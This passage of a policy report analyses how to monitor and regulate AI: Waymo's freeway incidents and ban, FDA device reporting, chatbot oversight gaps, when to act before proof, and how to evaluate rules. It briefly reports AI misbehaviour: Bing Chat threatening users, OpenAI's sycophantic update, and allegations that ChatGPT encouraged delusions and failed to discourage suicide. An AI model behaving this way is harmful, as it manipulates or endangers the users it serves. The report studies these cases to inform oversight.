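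Waymo did this analysis itself. Outsiders can compare its crash counts with the reports it must file with NHTSA, but the federal order doesn't require it to disclose how many miles its cars drive. A regulator should ask for the mileage by city, type of road and software version, and have someone else repeat the calculation.

The result can change a good deal depending on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Police records miss many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report most of its own, so analysts have to estimate the missing human crashes. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Using that average is fair if robotaxis replace average drivers, but a city choosing between robotaxis and professional taxi drivers needs a stricter comparison. If sober professionals had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% advantage would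 shrink to 64%, which would still be a large improvement.

Crash rates on freeways differ from those on city streets. Waymo had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), so most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads. The overall figure is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people in ordinary city traffic, but it is weak evidence about freeways and even weaker evidence about freeway roadworks.

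On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a different freeway. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the events on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

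An analyst who looks only at a fleet's average crash rate can miss a dangerous specific fault. Suppose that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the 270 million miles, and Waymo had 180. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 runs past active roadworks, or 27,000 miles in all, and that the cars injure ten workers there in separate crashes. Waymo's total rises to 190, and its advantage over human drivers falls only from 82% to 81%. Yet its rate near roadworks is about 370 injury crashes per million miles, more than 500 times its rate elsewhere.

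The lack of injuries so far is not very reassuring either. If cars had entered closures ten times without hurting anyone, the risk of injury could still be about one in four per entry. The federal crash data would contain none of these events, because NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact.

The strongest evidence for the ban was that the problem came back in November, despite earlier measures to prevent it. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and that restrictions and corrective measures followed. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to prevent further incidents.

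The best objection to the ban is that it may send some passengers back to human drivers, who may crash more often on freeways. To weigh that risk, the DMV would need Waymo's freeway miles and injuries reported separately from those on other roads. For now the ban is defensible, because narrower measures had already failed and roadworkers have little protection from a car. It also leaves Waymo's city service running, and it lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Under the older rules, the DMV could have imposed such a limit only with Waymo's agreement, as when it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023. Otherwise it would have had to suspend or revoke the whole permit.

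### Why reports on medical AI are harder to use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for decades. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE.

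Medical device reports to the FDA often don't show whether AI contributed to the problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI, but another 148 contained too little information to tell. The share potentially related to AI could therefore be from 25% to 60%.

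The system also detects broken equipment better than bad advice. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues examined 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Problems with the device itself accounted for 93% of the events. The other 7% concerned the way people used the device, and these were about four times as likely to involve harm. Bad advice is harder to notice than a scanner that won't start. When a program overlooks a tumour, its result looks normal, and if a doctor finds the tumour a year later, nobody may think of the software.

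MAUDE also lacks exposure data, and the FDA warns users not to calculate rates from its reports alone.

Since 2025 the FDA has paid more attention to how AI devices perform in use. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their lifecycle, which recommended that companies describe in their applications how they would monitor performance after release. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure real-world performance, including which measures to use, how to detect gradual decline and what should trigger a response. Neither document requires companies to send the FDA regular accuracy figures.

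Such figures would reveal errors that nobody reports. Suppose a program clears 100,000 scans a year as normal, and 500 of them contain a cancer it missed. MAUDE might receive no reports of these errors. If radiologists re-read a random 2,000 of those scans, they would probably find about ten missed cancers. From ten cases, the FDA could estimate that the yearly total was probably between 240 and 920. That range is wide, but it is far more useful than having no reports.

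### The conditions chatbots lack

Monitoring was useful for driverless cars because there was a known operator, a measure of exposure, a duty to report, and an authority that could suspend operations. Medical AI meets some of these conditions, and general-purpose chatbots meet fewer.

| Condition | Driverless cars in California | AI medical devices in the US | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
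| Known operator | Yes, the permit holder | Yes, usually a hospital or clinic | Yes for a company's own service, often not for downloaded models |
| Measure of exposure | Yes, miles | Not in MAUDE | Companies have it but rarely have to share it |
| Duty to report | Yes, including many minor crashes | Yes, for serious harm and some malfunctions | Only for some companies, and mainly for severe events |
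| Power to suspend | Yes, for all driving or only some roads | Yes, the FDA can order recalls | In the EU for general-purpose models, but not under California's SB 53 |

The clearest gaps in chatbot monitoring are the lack of compulsory exposure data and of a general duty to report ordinary harm. Abraham and colleagues could check news-based incident records for driverless cars only because California requires companies to report collisions and mileage. Nobody can run the same check on chatbots without comparable reports.

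Regulators' power to suspend AI models is less complete than their power to suspend driverless cars. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The shutdown power in California's Assembly Bill 1 is still only a proposal.

Even if all four conditions were met, chatbots would be harder to monitor than cars. A crash happens at a known time and place, usually in front of witnesses, and the car records it. A hospital that treats a chatbot user may never learn about the conversation. A law that only required chatbot companies to report the injuries they knew about would probably produce a database more like MAUDE than California's collision records.

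## Deciding when to regulate, choosing the response and checking that it worked

Regulators rarely have proof when they have to decide on a rule. They may have a signal from complaints, a rough harm rate or a worrying test result, and they can act on that or wait for more evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) centres on this evidence dilemma, which SB 53 is meant to ease. It attributes the dilemma partly to company secrecy and partly to gaps in the science, since researchers can't yet reliably predict what a model will do. The report deliberately recommends no policy, so it leaves open whether acting too early or too late is the worse mistake.

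### The argument for gathering evidence first

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on advanced AI, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him and critiques such arguments. Its main target is a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, which argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind a "highly committal" policy before adopting it.

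The argument has four premises:

1. A demanding rule is costly. It can block useful products, and it is hard to remove once companies and officials have organised their work around it.
2. A rule prevents harm only if it addresses the real cause, which a regulator can't identify without evidence.
3. What matters is the marginal risk, the harm that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. For some of the most feared harms, experts disagree about how large that is.
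4. Better evidence will arrive before the delay does much damage.

If all four are true, the regulator should wait. The first three are often reasonable. For example, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed how hard it is to measure what a chatbot adds beyond internet access. The fourth usually goes unstated, although the conclusion depends on it.

### Why the evidence may not arrive in time

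Casper and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the fourth premise. One is that a dangerous system can work well for years. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because of that record. Nine successes are compatible with a risk of up to 28% per flight, by the method this report applied to a hospital chatbot's clean record.

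Another reason is that companies hold much of the evidence. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and managerial choices that led to it. Evidence is also scarcer for harms that are hard to measure. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults a group of people, but subtler bias in how it describes them is more difficult to detect.

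Finally, demanding strong proof before regulating favours whoever benefits from inaction. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues describe similar delays over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also point out that five of the essay's 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, which the essay did not disclose.

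Those ties are a good reason to examine the essay's argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that this one is. Biased evidence can also exaggerate a harm, as when news-based databases overrepresent dramatic incidents. The point about company data is stronger, because if providers have no duty to share their logs, a regulator that waits a year may know no more than it does now.

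### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label, because the label provides information.

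They list 15 process rules for AI, including registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting on use and impact after release, and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these rules and the United States had fully adopted one.

The two sides largely agree here. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, monitoring and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that the essay gave regulators no particular role in them. People on the evidence-first side have since asked for laws that protect independent researchers and make large AI companies disclose more. Newsom himself signed SB 53 a year after his veto. Ziosi and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public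 bodies check the claims.

Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about how easily process rules work. They describe the cost of some misdirected paperwork as practically negligible, which may be true for a company that spends billions on computing but not for a small deployer. Paperwork can also yield little evidence. New York's law on hiring audits, a process rule, has produced few useful audits. Such a rule needs a precise measure and someone to check the results.

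Unlike voluntary disclosure, a duty to document risks does not let companies choose to leave known dangers unrecorded. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about documents in which an engineer notes a possible defect, since an opposing lawyer could use them in court. A company that follows such advice may have no written record of a danger that its staff know about.

The remaining disagreement concerns substantive rules, and how likely a harm has to be before a regulator restricts a product.

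### A two-year example

When to regulate depends on the costs of the rule and of the harm. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a type of chatbot causes a serious harm. If the harm is real, it costs society €100 million a year. A rule would prevent it completely but would cost €20 million a year in compliance and lost benefits. After one year, the regulator will know whether the harm is real.

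| Choice | Expected cost, year 1 | Expected cost, year 2 | Total | Total if the harm costs 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule in either year | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 30 | 6 | 36 | 66 |
| Permanent rule | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Provisional rule, reviewed after a year | 20 | 6 | 26 | 26 |

A regulator that waits accepts an expected harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30 in the first year. In the second year, it adopts the rule only if the harm is real, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The provisional rule costs 20 in the first year, and the regulator keeps it only if the harm is real, so the expected cost in the second year is again 6.

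A real regulator won't know that the probability is 30%, but it can work out how high the probability must be to justify the provisional rule. The rule has a lower expected cost than waiting when the probability times 100 exceeds 20, which means any probability above 20%. A regulator that insisted on "more likely than not" would wait even at 30%, at an extra expected cost of 10. If the harm costs 200 a year, the threshold falls to 10%.

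The provisional rule is the best choice only if it still lets the regulator learn. A rule that makes chatbots check a patient's medicines does, because the regulator can see from the logs how often the check stopped a dangerous answer. A ban would leave no conversations to study, so after a year the regulator would know no more than before. Its best choice would then be to keep the ban, for a total of 40, compared with 36 for waiting. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting 5% of use continue under close supervision, which would add about 1.5 in expected harm, whereas learning saves 14. If the suspected harm is death, however, such a trial may be indefensible, and the regulator would need evidence from laboratory tests or from countries that still allow the product.

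The result also depends on how often the regulator withdraws rules that prove unnecessary. If it never does, the provisional rule is permanent and the expected total is 40. If it does so half the time, the expected total is 33, which is still better than waiting. Waiting is better only if the regulator would withdraw fewer than about 29% of unnecessary rules.

The figure of 36 for waiting assumes that the year produces an answer. If no data arrive, the regulator faces the same uncertainty in the second year, and the best it can then do is adopt the rule for 20, which brings the total to 50. Waiting for evidence without requiring anyone to collect it is therefore worse than either kind of rule.

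### Matching the response to the finding

A regulator that decides to act still has to choose a response, which should depend on what monitoring has found.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the exposure | A duty to supply data | Police forces report how many face-recognition searches they run |
| The harm rate is rising | A change to the product | The chatbot company repairs or withdraws a faulty update |
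| One group suffers most of the harm | Protection for that group | The benefits agency checks shift workers' payslips before it acts on a flag |
| The harm is ongoing | A tolerance limit | A provider must act if bad answers to people in distress exceed a set share |
| The harm is irreversible | Action before proof | A developer adds safeguards before it releases a model that might help make a biological weapon |

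When several findings apply, the regulator should impose the data duty first, because without exposure data it may order an unnecessary repair. The duty is also a small enough burden to impose on suspicion alone.

Protecting one group can prevent much of the harm while restricting far fewer users than a general rule would. If 5% of users suffer 80% of the harm, a fully effective safeguard for them removes most of it and leaves the other 95% of users unaffected. Identifying the vulnerable users is difficult. Gomez and colleagues note that developers already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental health risk, but that existing severity scales don't account for who is affected. They suggest rating the same incident as more severe when it affects a vulnerable person. A safeguard based on predicted age will miss some children and restrict some adults, so the regulator should ask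 for both error rates.

The best response may be to act on something other than the AI system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. These controls also work against an attacker who never used a chatbot, so they are worth considering even when experts disagree about how much AI adds to the risk.

A regulator should also ask whether companies would solve the problem without a rule. They have good reason to fix faults that drive customers away, but less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, such as the victims of sexualised deepfakes.

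The response also has to fit the regulator's resources. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. An agency that small could check quarterly figures from a few providers but could not inspect every product built on their models.

### Tolerance limits for ongoing harm

The finance industry already watches ongoing harms for unusual changes. Banks compare their fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a limit set in advance. The Bank of England similarly makes financial firms decide how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose three steps for doing the same with AI:

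1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI counts users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential". The two overlap, but nobody can add them up.
2. Measure continuously. Companies have so far published occasional studies, which can't show a change from one month to the next.
3. Set the limits. A limit could respond to a sudden rise, a smaller rise that lasts, or any rate above a fixed level.

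If companies skip the first two steps, each will in effect choose its own baseline.

Suppose clinicians grade 1,000 randomly chosen conversations about self-harm each month, and 10% of the chatbot's answers have usually been bad. The provider has to investigate if the clinicians find more than 130 bad answers in one month, or more than 115 in each of three consecutive months. If the true share is still 10%, chance will hardly ever trigger an investigation. If it rises to 15%, the first rule has about a 96% chance of triggering one within a month. If it rises to 12%, the two rules together would trigger one within three months only about half the time.

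A limit based on a past average treats the existing level of harm as acceptable. A chatbot that has always given bad answers to 10% of people in distress would never trigger these alarms, and neither would one that got slightly worse every year if the provider kept updating the baseline. The regulator should therefore freeze the baseline and add a ceiling based on how much harm the public will accept. It should also track the total amount of harm, which can grow with use without setting off an alarm.

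### When to act before proof

Regulating before harm is proven makes most sense when nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Gomez and colleagues assess reversibility by asking whether anyone could contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore the technology and return society to its earlier state. OpenAI's sycophantic update was largely reversible because the company could withdraw it within days. However, if someone steals a model's weights, the developer can fix the security flaw but can't recall the copies.

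A decision to act still needs some evidence. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. That is a sensible way to decide under uncertainty, but Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before it releases a model. A regulator could fill this gap with a rule that specifies the test, the result that triggers a response and the response itself. Many developers already use such "if-then commitments" voluntarily, and people who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still be able to agree on what to do if it does.

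Early action should be easy to reverse where possible. A developer can release a model to a few hundred users and widen access if no problem emerges, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. California's DMV was able to suspend Cruise's driverless permits after one crash partly because it could have restored them later.

### Using the laws that already exist

A regulator may not need a new rule. US agencies already have recall powers. Civil rights and consumer protection laws also cover harms such as discrimination, according to a White House document that Gailmard and colleagues cite.

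The largest current test concerns ChatGPT. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

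Such suits have two advantages over new legislation. The states can start immediately, and a court can make the company hand over internal documents that no reporting law covers. That evidence could help legislators even if the states lose. But the complaints are still allegations, and a regulator shouldn't count them as findings.

Cases that depend on harm to particular people may be difficult to prove. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims often can't trace a harm to a specific design choice, and that responsibility may lie with the developer, the company that built the application, the deployer or the user. In addition, a judgment against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. If monitoring shows the same fault in every major chatbot, a general rule is fairer and faster than a series of lawsuits.

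### How to check that a rule worked

The regulator should plan the evaluation before a rule takes effect, because nobody can measure the starting point afterwards. The evaluation needs a baseline, a comparison group and a review date.

The baseline has to use a measure that can show a change. Suppose the rule on checking medicines cuts the bleeds linked to our clinic chatbot from eight a year to four. Even if the rule had no effect, chance would produce four or fewer bleeds in about one year in ten. Dangerous answers are much more common than bleeds, so the regulator can detect a change in them sooner, although it should confirm that fewer dangerous answers lead to fewer injuries.

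A comparison group shows what would have happened without the rule. Suppose the regulator randomly chooses half of the clinics to start using the check six months early. In those clinics, the share of dangerous answers about medicines falls from 2% to 1%. In the others it falls from 2% to 1.6%, because the company has also improved its model. The check accounts for a fall of about 0.6 percentage points, not the full point suggested by a before-and-after comparison. Experts would need to grade roughly 5,000 answers from each set of clinics to distinguish that 0.6-point difference from chance. The deepfake study made its estimates for laws and platform policies without a comparison group.

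Countries make poorer comparison groups for AI rules because a provider that changes its model to satisfy one government may release the same model everywhere. The harm rate would then fall in both the country with the rule and the country without it, and the rule would appear to have had no effect.

### What happened after states passed data-breach laws

One such evaluation examined the laws that require organisations to tell people when their personal data have leaked. Every US state passed one between 2003 and 2018, at different times and with different provisions. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used these differences and about 20 years of Federal Trade Commission data on complaints per 100,000 people to estimate which provisions reduce identity theft.

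The simplest method compares two states. In Kesari's illustration, Colorado adopted a law, and complaints there fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 between 2006 and 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have had the same rise of 4.5, the law reduced complaints by 8 per 100,000. But this works only if complaints in the two states followed similar trends beforehand.

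Kesari therefore built a "synthetic" version of each state that adopted the provision, using a weighted average of states that lacked it. A computer chose the weights so that the average closely followed the real state's complaints in the years before the law. The gap between the real and synthetic states after the law is the estimated effect, which Kesari averaged across the adopting states.

| Provision | Estimated change in complaints |
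|---|---|
| Notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notify the state regulator too | −9.6% |
| Notify credit reporting agencies too | −7.7% |
| Notify within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Let consumers sue | −3.4% |
| Include encrypted data if the thief may also have the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

Kesari concludes that it helps to inform organisations with more expertise and resources than the average consumer. This supports reporting AI incidents to a regulator that can investigate, as well as warning users. The increase in the last row also fits the argument against a broad duty to report trivial events. One possible explanation is that companies invest more in security when doing so can spare them a public notice.

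These estimates are less certain than they look. Kesari's summary of the results gives no margins of error. The controls include internet access, age and education, but not the other provisions, so if a state adopted several at once, the estimate for one may include the effects of the rest. Companies that operate nationally may also have improved their security in every state, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

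Earlier studies reached different results. One found that encryption rules and time limits increased identity theft, and another found that breach laws had no effect on it. The best provisions could plausibly reduce identity theft by around 10%, but that figure is not safe to use in a forecast for AI.

The money figures need checking as well. Kesari puts the annual cost of having no low-risk exemption at $345 million. Applying the formula used for the other figures to the stated rise of 5.15 complaints per 100,000 gives about $117 million. The published figure matches a rise of 15.15, so it probably comes from a typing error. Anyone who relies on an evaluation should repeat at least the simple calculations.

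### When the rule itself raises the count

Kesari considers another explanation for the 4.9% increase. States without the exemption may have sent out more notices, which made more people aware of identity theft and prompted complaints even if thefts did not rise. Kesari doubts this because there is little evidence that notices increase complaints. However, a law that directly requires companies to report incidents is expected to increase reports.

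Suppose a country introduces the medicine check and a duty to report harm on the same day. The number of people harmed falls from 1,000 to 700 a year, but the share of cases reported rises from 10% to 40%. The regulator's count grows from 100 to 280, and critics conclude that the check has failed.

The regulator can avoid this by starting the reporting duty at least a year before the check. If 40% of cases are reported in both years, the count falls from 400 to 280, which correctly shows a 30% improvement. But the share of cases reported will probably keep rising for a while as companies learn what the law requires, so the regulator also needs a measure that the duty doesn't affect, such as a regular review of hospital records or the random sample of graded answers.

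### Setting the review date

When a regulator issues a provisional rule, it should specify the review date, the measure reviewers will use, and the results that would lead it to keep, change or withdraw the rule. Otherwise, once the results are in, the company and its critics will each choose the measure that suits them.

Some legislators prefer a rule that expires automatically unless they renew it. That prevents a useless rule from surviving through neglect, but it also lets a useful one lapse through neglect. In the two-year example, there is a 70% chance that the rule is unneeded, and keeping an unneeded rule for the second year wastes 20, so the expected loss is 14. There is a 30% chance that the rule is needed, and letting a needed rule lapse adds 80 in losses, so the expected loss is 24. If both kinds of neglect are equally likely, it is better to keep the rule in force until the regulator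 decides. The law should then set a deadline for that decision and require the regulator to publish its reasons.
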